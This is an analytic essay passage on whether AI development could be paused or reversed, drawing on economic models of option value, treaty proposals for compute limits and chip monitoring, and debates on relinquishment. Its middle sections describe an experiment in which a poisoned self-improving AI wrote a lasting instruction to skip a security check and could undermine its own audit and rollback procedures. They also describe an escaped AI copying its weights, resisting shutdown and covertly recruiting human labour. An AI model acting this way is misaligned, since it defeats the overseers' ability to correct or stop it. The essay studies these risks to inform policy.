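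According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano wants to pause progress on frontier algorithms at this point until security and alignment are ready. (Alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend.) The podcast's host says Christiano sees a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, an AI capable of overthrowing the government could exist within a year. Algorithmic progress is nearly impossible to take back, so a pause would keep new methods from appearing but could not remove those already found. If Christiano is right about the danger, the timing of a pause therefore matters a great deal.

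Undoing the effects of automated research may be difficult even inside a laboratory. Engineers can save each version of a model and return to an earlier one if a later one goes wrong, but they have to know which version was the last good one. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with an AI system that could rewrite both its working instructions and its own method of improvement. When the experimenters planted misleading examples among its test tasks, the system added a permanent instruction to skip a standard security check on websites. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean examples.

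The experimenters knew what to look for because they had planted the fault themselves. In a real laboratory, engineers might notice such a fault only many versions later, and would then have to discard everything built on it. Pu and colleagues add that a system able to change the procedures for auditing it or restoring earlier versions could undermine human oversight. Reversal during this stage therefore depends on records and old copies that the AI systems cannot alter.

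If automation caused human researchers to lose their skills, destroying every copy of the models would set the technology back much further than it would today.

### After people have lost control

People could lose control suddenly if a capable system escaped its developer. Such a system could obtain computing power, copy its weights to new machines and adapt to attempts to shut it down. Barnett notes that some systems with these abilities might spread widely without being able to do great harm. If a dangerous one spread this way, its developer could no longer withdraw it.

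The research organisation RAND has studied emergency measures for that situation. According to Barnett's summary of its report, they include disrupting electronics over a wide area and trying to shut down the global internet. These might not work either, because some data centres are shielded. They would also do enormous damage to the people they were meant to protect, since hospitals, banks and food suppliers use the same networks. Such measures might still be preferable to extinction, but a government would have to take them quickly, on uncertain evidence, and other governments might see them as an attack.

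If emergency measures failed, development might still stop for one of Chalmers's reasons. The machines might run short of chips or good ideas, or they might not want to build successors. Erdil and Kokotajlo discussed the related question of how well future AI systems would treat people, and disagreed about how reassuring it is that today's systems mostly seem nice. Undoing the effects of a singularity would also depend on how the machines treated people. Very capable machines might have the knowledge and resources to restore what people had lost, but people could no longer make them do it.

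People could also lose control gradually, without an AI escaping or any other single event they would recognise as the moment of loss. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed people. Companies needed workers and customers, and governments needed taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does this work more cheaply, those institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. Each replacement may look sensible to whoever makes it. People would still vote and buy things, but their choices would have less influence, and they would have fewer ways to change course.

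In this scenario, people might still be physically able to switch the machines off for a long time, but no group would have both the will and the power to do it. By Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's standard, the change would then be practically irreversible. Barnett rates society's dependence on AI as difficult to reverse rather than almost impossible, which seems right for the early stages. A country can retrain its civil servants, but this would be much harder if the officials who had to order the retraining relied on AI for their information and advice.

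Kulveit and colleagues warn about a mechanism, but nobody has shown that the process must run to completion. Institutions sometimes protect people whose labour they do not need, such as pensioners. But pensioners can vote, and many have children who work. It is unknown whether such protection would last in an economy that needed hardly any workers.

### Would stopping the machines stop humanity?

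The claim that halting technology would halt the human species depends on humans doing the inventing. If machines took over, they could continue inventing even if human research were banned. Invention could also stop without ending the species, because people could stop the machines and go on living with the tools they already had.

AI still depends on people for its chips and electricity. Barnett describes chipmaking as one of the most complex industrial processes ever developed, and notes that new manufacturing methods have historically taken decades to mature. People also build the power stations, repair the cables and replace broken parts in data centres. Robots are far from taking over this work. Patel reports Erdil's prediction that by next year AI will be able to control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. If everyone stopped working tomorrow, AI systems would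 stop too once the power failed.

This dependence gives people two ways to stop machines that have escaped their control. They could cut off the electricity or, much more slowly, close the chip factories. A data centre without electricity stops when its backup supply runs out, but closing the factories would leave every existing chip in place. If a tenth of the working chips failed each year, 59 percent would still work after five years. If training efficiency had meanwhile improved threefold a year, the surviving chips could do training that would have taken about 140 times the original number of chips at the start. Closing the factories would therefore restrain the machines only if their research also slowed.

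Even if the machines depended on people for chips and electricity, people might not be able to control them. Workers in chip factories and power stations in several countries would have to know that something was wrong, agree about it and act together. Their employers might be earning a great deal from the machines and so have a reason to keep them running. An AI system that needed human labour could also pay for it or persuade people to provide it, without telling them what it was for.

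The second half of the argument, that people could live without the machines, is clearly true today. Italian programmers kept working when they lost ChatGPT, and farms produced food long before AI existed. But this half of the argument could become false, as it did for synthetic ammonia. If AI systems ran the farms, power grids and hospitals for a few decades, and the people who used to run them retired without successors, switching the machines off could kill many people. The slogan would then be partly true of this one technology, although people who still knew how to farm could survive.

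The danger would be greatest if machines learned to run factories and power stations without people while people still depended on machines for food. People would have lost their main way to stop the machines, and would suffer most if the machines stopped.

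## How should the risk of irreversible harm change the decision to adopt a technology?

A society that lets machines run its farms and power stations may later be unable to switch them off. It could protect itself by waiting before it hands over control, but waiting also has drawbacks. Economists have studied such choices since the 1970s, starting with the development of wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the French economist Claude Henry independently asked whether to develop a wilderness when nobody yet knows how much people will value it later. An owner who waits can still build next year, whereas building destroys the wilderness permanently.

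This difference gives waiting an extra value, which economists call option value. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, describes it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Waiting has this value only if the outcome is uncertain, the step is hard to undo and people will learn more in the meantime.

### Waiting for news

Suppose a technology yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. With probability 0.2, it proves harmful and causes a loss of 60 in the second period instead. When the second period begins, everyone learns whether the technology is harmful.

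An ordinary expected-value calculation compares adopting the technology now with never adopting it. If adoption cannot be reversed, adopting now is worth 10 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = 6 and never adopting is worth 0, so adopting now is the better of the two. But people could also wait to learn whether the technology is safe and adopt it only if it is, which is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. Waiting forgoes the first 10 but avoids the 20% chance of losing 60.

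If people can abandon the technology as soon as they learn it is harmful, adopting now is worth 10 + 0.8 × 10 = 18, while waiting is still worth 8.

Now suppose people can discover the harm only by using the technology, so they learn nothing by waiting. Adopting in the second period would have an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −4, so people who waited would never adopt, and waiting is worth 0.

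| | Adopt now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Time reveals the harm, no way back | 6 | 8 |
| Time reveals the harm, people can go back | 18 | 8 |
| Only use reveals the harm, no way back | 6 | 0 |

In the last row adoption wins even though the lesson comes too late to help anyone.

The choice also depends on the probability of harm, *p*. Adopting with no way back is worth 20 − 70*p*, and waiting for news is worth 10 − 10*p*. Adopting has a positive expected value whenever *p* is below 29 percent, but waiting is worth more once *p* is above 17 percent. Between those figures, someone who ignores option value would adopt when waiting is better.

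The prospect of news raises the value of waiting from 0 to 8, but the news is worth only 2 to people, because without it they would adopt the technology and get 6. *Information and the concept of option value* draws this distinction between option value (here 8) and the value of information in the whole decision (here 2).

### If time reveals the danger

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply this reasoning to technologies that every industry could use, such as generative AI. In their model, each sector of the economy chooses between an old technology and a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, which does more damage the more capable the technology is. Some sectors would then be unable to switch back. They suggest, for example, that schools might be unable to give up ChatGPT even after it became clear that it harmed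 learning.

They also assume that people learn about the danger simply as time passes, however many sectors use the technology. A sector should adopt it when

extra output now > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × (loss if the sector is stuck)

Here *μ* is the current probability that the technology is disastrous, *λ* is the yearly rate at which a disaster would arrive in that case, and *η* is the probability that the sector could not switch back.

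In their illustration, Acemoglu and Lensman use an initial *μ* of 20 percent, a *λ* of 5 percent and an *η* of one half. Each year without a disaster lowers *μ*, which by their formula falls to about 8 percent after 20 years and 3 percent after 40. Adoption should therefore start slowly, in the least dangerous sectors, and speed up later. If the new technology raises growth from 2 to 2.6 percent a year, full adoption should take about 40 years.

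In this model, if the technology raises growth to 3.8 percent, full adoption should take almost 60 years. A better technology should spread more slowly because the possible damage grows with its abilities. Faster growth also makes the distant future a larger part of what is at stake, so a few years' delay matters less. The result holds only if the potential damage is large, and in sectors where it is small, faster growth favours faster adoption.

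A single company can face a similar paradox for a different reason. According to *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), faster progress in AI can make it better for a firm to wait, or to run a pilot, than to commit fully to today's system. The effect is strongest when parts of that system would be hard to replace later. The firm risks being stuck with an outdated product, which is much less serious than a disaster.

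The figures of 40 and 60 years are not forecasts, because nobody has measured what share of sectors would be stuck. Acemoglu and Lensman warn that their conclusions depend on their assumptions. They mention that early use might help people learn about the danger, but leave that for later work.

### If people learn by using it

The economist Joshua Gans built his reply around that possibility. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024), a planner chooses how widely to adopt AI in each of two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of the economy that uses it. The planner therefore learns nothing about harm if no one uses AI, which is one half of the Collingridge dilemma.

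Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods and, if harmful, also does damage of 3 in each. A planner who cannot learn whether AI is harmful should adopt it only if the probability of harm is below one third. If using AI in the first period reveals the harm and the planner can then withdraw it, the limit rises to one half (ignoring discounting). Between these two limits, the planner accepts an expected loss in the first period to find out whether AI is harmful.

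Gans compares learning by use with "lab learning", his name for Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that time alone is enough for learning. The table shows how each affects adoption in the first period, compared with a world where nobody can learn. An optimist is a planner who would adopt AI even without learning, and a pessimist is one who would not.

| | People can go back | People cannot go back |
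|---|---|---|
| **Use reveals the harm** | Adopt faster | Optimists slow down; pessimists may speed up |
| **Time reveals the harm** | No change | Optimists slow down; pessimists still don't adopt |

The chance to learn from using a technology is therefore a clear reason to adopt it quickly only if people can reverse the adoption. If they cannot, even Gans's optimist becomes more cautious.

Which kind of learning applies depends on the harm. Gans thinks laboratories work well for products such as drugs, but can miss what happens once people change their behaviour. His example, too, is the classroom, where AI might discourage students at first but later give them new ways to learn. Past technologies have caused both kinds of harm. An article in Business & Finance recalls that one inventor, Thomas Midgley, was responsible for both leaded petrol and Freon, a CFC refrigerant. Doctors foresaw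 the harm from leaded petrol, but the harm from Freon came to light only after decades of use.

Gans was writing mainly about lost jobs, misinformation and cyber attacks, which a society can survive and respond to. If the harm is extinction, nobody is left to learn from it, so his argument applies only to dangers preceded by smaller harms that serve as a warning.

A trial can reduce the conflict between the two positions. In the earlier example with no way back, suppose a tenth of the economy tries the technology and this is enough to reveal any harm. The trial is worth 1 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 6 = 7.8, almost as much as waiting for free news. But if the chance of discovering harm equals the share of users, as in Gans's model, the best trial covers about 92 percent of the economy and is worth only 6.1. The case for rapid adoption depends heavily on how much use it takes to reveal the harm. Close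 monitoring of a small trial could weaken that case.

### What a slower pace can buy

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow people to learn in both ways. In their model, a firm decides in each period how far to scale up a technology. The firm is more willing to take risks than society is, because it gains more from success or suffers less from harm. The level of the technology can never fall.

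They prove that the best safeguard against the worst case is a speed limit that the regulator adjusts as it learns. The firm may not exceed the limit, and pays no tax or penalty below it. A firm that likes risk will go slower than the limit only if it has reason to worry, so its caution also helps society. Going slowly preserves the option of halting later at a level that is still safe.

The assumption that technology never regresses is more plausible for knowledge than for use. In *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), Koh and Sanguanmoo justified it by noting that "once we have learnt to build bombs, we will always know how to". Fogbank is only a partial exception, since the knowledge of how to make it faded but was later recovered. Use is easier to reverse, as the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 showed.

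A slower pace can also give researchers time to make a technology safer. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates the danger of training a stronger model with unknown properties from the danger of keeping existing models in use. A pause in development removes the first danger while it lasts but not the second, so its value depends on how much safety research people do in the meantime.

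Gan models a laboratory that spends the first months entirely on safety research and only then follows its original development path. Because its computing power quadruples every year, a laboratory that starts a year late can keep to the original pace with one eighth of its chips instead of half, which leaves more for safety research. In the main scenario, the delay lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 8 percent, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services. The 75 percent comes from an example by the AI Futures Project. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, and if it is much less productive than Gan assumes, the same reduction in risk would take far longer.

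### The cost of delay

Waiting also causes irreversible harm, because people who die during a delay cannot benefit from the technology. Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence might cure most of what kills them.

In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it raises life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *x* below 97 percent. This limit depends almost entirely on the assumed lifespan. If people gained only 20 years, it would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent.

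Those limits apply when the only choice is to adopt the technology now or never. When Bostrom lets safety improve over time, a delay is often best, but usually of less than ten years, because a long wait is unnecessary if safety improves very fast and useless if it improves very slowly. In many of his scenarios, the best course is to build the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely, because researchers learn most from studying the actual system.

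Even by Bostrom's standard, a delay can be justified. About 170,000 people die each day, so delaying superintelligence by a year would lose at most about 62 million lives, or 0.75 percent of the world's population, even if superintelligence would end all deaths at once. If the delay lowers the chance that superintelligence kills everyone by more than 0.75 percentage points, it saves more existing people than it loses, on average.

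In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls accelerating AI in present circumstances "abhorrent". One weakness of Bostrom's calculation is that it counts only people alive now. Extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, and Bostrom notes that his earlier work found very long delays could be justified if those generations are counted.

### Growth against extinction

Delay also means forgoing prosperity. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction faster growth is worth. In his first model, AI makes the economy grow by 10 percent a year but brings a 1 percent risk of extinction for each year it runs. He says he made up the risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

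Whether to adopt a technology that risks irreversible harm depends on the value of life. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year. This multiple rises as people get richer. Society should run the AI until this multiple equals the ratio of growth to risk, here 10/1 = 10, and then stop.

How soon that happens depends on *γ*, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With *γ* = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. The multiple is then 6 + ln *c*, where *c* is consumption relative to today, and it reaches 10 when *c* is about 55. With *γ* = 2, well-being approaches a ceiling as consumption rises, and the multiple is 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 when *c* is only 1.57.

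| *γ* | Years of running the AI | Consumption afterwards | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

If the risk is 2 percent a year, the ratio is 5. This is below 6, so society should shut the AI down immediately whatever the value of *γ*.

Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk at the start. With *γ* = 2, society should accept a risk of up to 4.9 percent in exchange for growth of 10 percent a year. Even a singularity that made consumption infinite would justify a risk of only 7.1 percent, because well-being has a ceiling. But if AI also halved the death rate, so that people lived for 200 years instead of 100, the limits would rise to about 29 and 30 percent. Longer lives offset the risk of death directly, whereas extra wealth offsets it less as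 people get richer.

Both models treat a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Jones notes that many people would disagree, and their view would lower the limits. The models also leave out the possibility of making AI safer first. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, extended the models to cover pauses, and in a corrected calculation from August 2025, a pause is best under some assumptions. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, concludes that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing the risk is justified in most scenarios considered, even if future generations count for nothing.

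### If shutting down is harder than expected

Jones's first model assumes that society can stop the AI on the chosen day. He says that how to do this is an important issue but sets it aside. If nobody could stop the AI and the 1 percent yearly risk continued, a society that had planned to run it for 4.5 years and accept a 4 percent risk would instead face a risk of 33 percent after 40 years and 63 percent after a century. Advice to shut down immediately would be useless once the AI was running, so society would have to decide before starting it. Jones's second model suits that situation better because society makes the whole choice at the start.

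Bostrom's advice to build quickly and pause afterwards also assumes that people could, for months or years, keep a finished superintelligence from escaping and keep anyone else from launching it.

Acemoglu and Lensman's model supports earlier adoption if switching back is easier than they assume. Lowering *η* from one half to one tenth in their formula brings full adoption forward from about 43 years to 22 at the lower growth rate, and from 59 to 34 at the higher one. If every sector could always switch back, each should adopt the new technology as soon as it becomes more productive than the old one.

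In practice, people may not know whether they could withdraw a technology after adopting it. Let *q* be the chance that they could not. In the two-period example where time reveals the harm, adopting now is worth 18 − 12*q* and waiting is worth 8, so people should adopt unless *q* is above 83 percent. If the harm is 600 instead of 60, adopting is worth 18 − 120*q*, and they should wait if *q* is above about 8 percent. People therefore need to be nearly certain that they could withdraw the technology if the harm would be catastrophic, while a reasonable hope of doing so is enough if it would be moderate.

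## Which policies would keep the option of stopping open, and at what cost?

Governments can try to keep the ability to stop or withdraw dangerous technologies, either by forbidding research on the most dangerous ones or by preparing the means to stop them later. Each approach restricts somebody, and most of the objections came up in a dispute in 2000.

### Joy, Kurzweil and relinquishment

Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, called for relinquishment in a 2000 *Wired* article, *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*. He wanted people to stop developing the most dangerous technologies by limiting their pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He worried about genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (building things atom by atom). Joy expected that small groups could misuse these technologies with knowledge alone, whereas nuclear weapons require rare materials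 and large factories. The products of these technologies might also copy themselves, so one mistake could spread.

Joy took hope from the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons. He wrote that it did so because they were hard to create but, once created, would be easy for terrorists or hostile states to copy. An international convention followed in 1972. The precedent is weaker than he suggests, because Sandberg points out that this treaty lacks enforcement, and Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that Boris Yeltsin admitted a violation while president of Russia.

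Joy accepted that enforcing relinquishment would be harder still. Because companies pursue these fields for profit, inspectors would have to examine commercial laboratories and computer networks, which would compromise privacy and trade secrets. Scientists would need a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and the courage to report violations.

Ray Kurzweil shared Joy's fears and says he helped alert Joy to the dangers. But in *Promise + Peril* (2000) he rejected giving up whole fields. He argued that nanotechnology results from many separate efforts to make things smaller, so there is no single project to cancel. He also argued that a broad ban would drive the work underground, leave the expertise to terrorists, and deny treatments to millions of sick people.

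Kurzweil proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment instead. Engineers would agree not to build machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment. A design by the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle would guard against unwanted copying by making machines get their copying instructions from a secure central server.

*Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future*, another reply to Joy, warns that coercive enforcement would turn a utopian fantasy into a "frightening dystopia". Kurzweil did not make this charge of tyranny, and even included computer-assisted police surveillance among the necessary protections, though he wanted to balance it against privacy.

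Kurzweil's main evidence that society can cope was its experience with computer viruses, which he estimated did less than a thousandth as much harm as computers and networks did good. But a defence that stops most attacks may not be enough against an engineered plague, even if it is good enough for office computers. His narrow ban also works only if engineers can separate the dangerous feature from the useful ones. That may be possible with self-copying in nanotechnology. In AI, the general ability that makes a model useful can also make it dangerous, so it is harder to say what a narrow ban should cover.

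### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom writes that "we can invent but we cannot un-invent". Societies have lost some skills, but too slowly and haphazardly for anyone to rely on forgetting a dangerous technology.

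Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A government that learned this first might ban nuclear physics, but it could not explain the ban without giving away the secret. Physicists would wonder why, and some would work it out. Once bombs began destroying cities, the government might confiscate glass and batteries, but pieces of glass would still be everywhere.

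The hypothesis states that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals from committing crimes in secret.
- No reliable mechanism exists for solving global problems that require cooperation.
- People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

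Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true but thinks nobody should be confident that it is false.

Persuading people not to want mass destruction would help little. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of would-be destroyers might reduce the risk from weapons that are easy to make by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how many such people a catastrophe would require. If the number required could lie anywhere in a 10,000-fold range, with each tenfold step equally likely, halving the number of destroyers would prevent disaster only when the number required is between half the original number and the original number, which is about 7.5 percent of cases.

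Bostrom describes preventive policing as the general remedy and illustrates it with a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a neck tag fitted with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the recordings and passes anything suspicious to officers, who can question the wearer or send the police. The system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of world output. It would not stop governments from attacking one another, so he adds much stronger global governance.

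He says almost nothing about the drawbacks, which he considers well known, and he doesn't claim that his argument settles the matter. One drawback is that the surveillance system that lets people stop a technology could itself become practically irreversible. A government that can intercept any plot can also intercept its opponents, so people might lose the ability to replace it.

Bostrom also mentions narrower protections against particular dangers. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so laboratories would not need their own synthesis machines. Governments could take a similar approach to AI by monitoring data centres instead of everyone's homes, because training a leading AI model still takes thousands of specialised chips.

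### Changing the order of inventions

Governments and funders can also try to change the order in which technologies arrive by slowing down dangerous ones and speeding up protective ones. Bostrom calls this differential technological development.

Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in 2040 and a defence against it in 2045, and that each year between the two carries a 2 percent chance of catastrophe. The total risk over those five years is about 10 percent. If researchers delay the technology by two years and bring the defence forward by two, the gap shrinks to one year and the risk falls to 2 percent.

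The strategy has an ancient precedent. Sandberg describes the Mohists, a school of thinkers in China's Warring States era, who helped cities under attack and spread knowledge of defensive warfare to make aggression impractical. He distinguishes three kinds of helpful technology. Safety technologies, such as carbon capture for power stations, reduce the harm another technology does. Defensive technologies protect people from the harmful technology, and substitutes replace it.

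Bostrom's clearest example of a technology to slow down is laser uranium enrichment. It could make bomb material easier to produce in small plants, and slightly cheaper nuclear energy would hardly make up for that. The United States has used secrecy orders on patents to restrict one such method. According to Sandberg, such orders reduce later invention in a field even after the government lifts them.

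Developing protective technologies before dangerous ones is difficult because we must know early enough which are which. It also cannot help for long if attack is permanently easier than defence, as Bostrom acknowledges. The approach suits AI best where the protective technology is easy to identify. For example, inspectors will need reliable ways to check what a chip is doing, and a halt would be much easier if engineers developed them before anyone trained a catastrophically dangerous model.

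### Training limits and monitored chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a detailed plan for halting AI development. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues, including Peter Barnett, work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Barnett's list of ways to lose control of AI builds on the plan. Under the plan, the United States and China would lead a coalition that takes five steps.

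1. **Limit training.** The limits count floating-point operations (FLOP), the single steps of arithmetic that a chip performs. The treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be free.
2. **Gather the chips.** Governments would find existing AI chips through sales records, electricity use, informants and inspections. Outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a widely used AI chip. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.
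3. **Check what the chips do.** Inspectors would at first need physical access, to make sure that a data centre was running existing models and not training a new one. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips could later do part of this work.
4. **Restrict research.** The coalition would ban research that makes general AI more capable or undermines the monitoring. Officials would interview researchers and encourage whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.
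5. **Enforce the rules.** Countries outside the treaty would face export controls and then sanctions. If those failed, members could disrupt a dangerous project by other means.

The upper limit is lower than the computation used to train some 2025 models. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using these models, but nobody could train another on that scale.

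The cluster rule makes a banned run slow, but it would not stop someone from secretly doing a run that needed approval. At half its peak speed, an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, so sixteen of them would take about two years to reach the upper limit but only about a week to reach the lower one. Ten small clusters working together could reach the upper limit in about ten weeks if the connections between them did not slow them down. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, shrinking the permitted size, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic.

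The plan restricts research because better methods would weaken a fixed limit on computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. They regret having to restrict research but see no alternative.

Under the restrictions, the world would forgo whatever benefits more capable general models might bring, though Scher and colleagues would permit narrower systems, such as self-driving cars. They also concede that the United States would give up its lead, that inspections might expose secrets, and that industry and financial markets would suffer.

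A halt by one country would achieve little. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, another country might catch up within a couple of years. They propose pressing every country to join, which could lead to a serious confrontation with one that refuses.

Governments could also abuse the power to monitor data centres and track researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. That would require a superintelligence that obeys its owners, and they don't think anyone is on track to build one. Their stronger argument is that a disobedient one could kill everyone. Its strength depends on how likely and how close such a machine is, and critics of a pause disagree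 with them about both. International oversight and narrow legal powers would reduce the danger of abuse, but the two governments with the most power over AI would also run the treaty.

Other critics would rather build defences and adapt, as people do with most dangerous technologies. Scher and colleagues expect AI to produce some weapons, perhaps biological ones, that are much cheaper to use than to defend against. Even in fields where defenders might eventually win, such as computer security, attackers could have the advantage for a time.

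The November 2025 plan leaves the use of existing models largely unrestricted because Scher and colleagues wanted to stop AI development before AI could automate AI research. That automation is now well under way, so a treaty signed today might have to restrict inference too, which would be more intrusive.

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes limits on the computation used to run AI as well as to train it. Aguirre would also make developers strictly liable for harm done by systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and would give safer designs legal protection. Companies could still build powerful "Tool AI" that lacks this combination. The proposal resembles Kurzweil's narrow relinquishment, but companies already sell general-purpose agents that act with little supervision, so the line between Tool AI and other systems would be hard to draw and unpopular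 to enforce.

### Barnett's cheaper measures

Barnett proposes five measures that governments could take without halting anything. The table lists them with their main drawbacks, some of which are matters of judgment.

| Measure | What it would make easier later | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Find existing chips, make new ones report their location, and steer small buyers towards renting | Gathering chips in monitored data centres | Buyers lose privacy, and a few cloud companies gain power |
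| Keep chipmaking concentrated by controlling exports of its equipment | Counting new chips | Excluded countries have more reason to build their own industry |
| Develop devices that can tell training from inference | Halting training while people keep using existing AI | Current prototypes might not withstand an attack by a state |
| Make companies report capabilities, incidents and chip stocks; protect whistleblowers | Noticing danger in time | Tests often miss important abilities |
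| Share information with rivals, especially between the United States and China | Agreeing on mutual inspections | Secrets may leak |

The third measure largely determines how much people would lose in a halt. If governments didn't trust the devices, Barnett notes, they might have to switch the chips off and let rivals check that the chips had no power. Everyone would then lose the AI services they already use. With reliable devices, a halt could leave those services running.

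These measures have option value, so they can be worthwhile even if governments probably never use them. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that governments will need a halt to prevent a disaster, and that preparation raises the chance that a halt succeeds from 30 to 50 percent. Preparation then prevents the disaster in 2 percent of cases, and is worth up to 2 percent of the disaster's cost.

Barnett expects the costs today to be fairly small, but a government that can locate and switch off every large group of chips could use this power against a company it dislikes. It might also act too early, because nobody knows where the points of no return lie. Barnett treats this uncertainty as a reason to prepare now. It is a weaker reason to halt now, because halting gives up benefits that preparing does not.

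### Reassuring a rival

A country may reject inspections because it fears what a more advanced rival would do with its lead. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could reassure such a country. Restraint here means a commitment not to use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. The United States would still develop the technology, so restraint is an alternative to a halt. Reassurance also matters for halting, because a frightened rival may speed up its own development or even attack first.

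The usual ways governments reassure each other work badly here. Spending money to show good intentions proves little, because an aggressive government would also pay to be left alone until it was too strong to oppose. A public promise is weak if breaking it would bring overwhelming power. Even a sincere government may change its mind or lose an election.

The United States could instead put valuable assets in escrow, which it would lose if it broke its promise. This would work only if the assets were worth more than the gain from breaking the promise, and that gain might be enormous. The United States could also try to build AI that refuses to help attack other countries. Developers cannot yet make AI refuse reliably, and rivals would need proof that no secret system existed. Obtaining that proof might require monitoring chips across the United States, much as a halt would.

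However, a rival may not need complete reassurance. Suppose it sees a 30 percent chance that AI can give one country a decisive advantage, a 50 percent chance that the United States will get there first, and a 20 percent chance that the United States would then attack. Multiplied together, these give a 3 percent chance of an attack. If diplomacy and other measures halve the last of the three figures, the overall risk falls to 1.5 percent, which may be too low to justify a war. Patell and Guest therefore recommend combining several imperfect measures.

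### How a halt would end

To work out how a worldwide halt could end, Finke looked for models in agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment. None of them sets a condition for declaring its purpose achieved and ending the whole treaty. Most only let individual countries leave. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

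Finke assumes a limit on training computation, which governments could raise in stages, and grades possible conditions for raising it.

| Condition for relaxing the limit | Does it track the real danger? | Is it easy to verify? | How free does it leave each country? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium |
| A country withdraws because of extraordinary events | Low | Low | High |
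| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium |
| Governments create a joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low |
| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium |

The condition that best reflects the danger is hard to define. For example, governments might require a capable model that produces no harmful output when well-paid testers attack it. Finke describes one system that did fairly well in such a test. When its developers opened it to the public, several people defeated its safeguards on all ten test cases within five days.

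Finke recommends a five-year agreement during which a new organisation proposes the conditions. If members could not agree on the conditions in that time, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A country could withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice, about the shortest time anyone has taken to build a leading data centre. This is meant to give members time to respond if an outsider begins to catch up.

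The recommendation makes the agreement easier to sign but also more likely to lapse. A government eager to resume development could block every proposed condition and then refuse the extension. Companies could spend the five years preparing to train much larger models on the day the limit expires. Scher and colleagues would keep the halt in force, possibly for decades, until researchers had a record of solving safety problems and experts agreed that the methods worked. That would better protect against resuming too soon, but it could keep useful technology from people long after the danger had passed.

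### Is AI inevitable?

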